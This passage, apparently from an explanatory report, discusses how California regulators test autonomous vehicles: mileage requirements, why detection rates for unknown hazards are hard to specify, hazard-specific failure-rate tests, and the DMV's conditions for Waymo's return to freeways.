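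California's testing requirement is easier to meet. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that developers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed as often as a human driver would usually finish a phase without such a crash, so 50,000 miles of testing can expose gross faults but not rare ones.

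#### Whether a regulator could demand a detection rate

A required detection rate for unknown hazards in general would mean little, because the result depends on which hazards the tester chose. A detector could find 95% of sofas pasted into road images and miss most closed lanes. The road-anomaly benchmarks have the same problem, and their rankings change a lot from one set of images to another.

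A failure rate for a specific hazard is much more practical. If a car handles 300 varied lane closures without an error, its developer can claim with about 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar closures. The regulator would also have to limit needless stops, or a car could pass the test by stopping at every cone. The test should score what the car does, because a car can detect a hazard and still drive into it, as happened in the flood.

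California is currently making this specific kind of demand. Potter reports that before Waymo's cars return to the freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The agency has given no timetable and has published no numerical threshold for "reliably".
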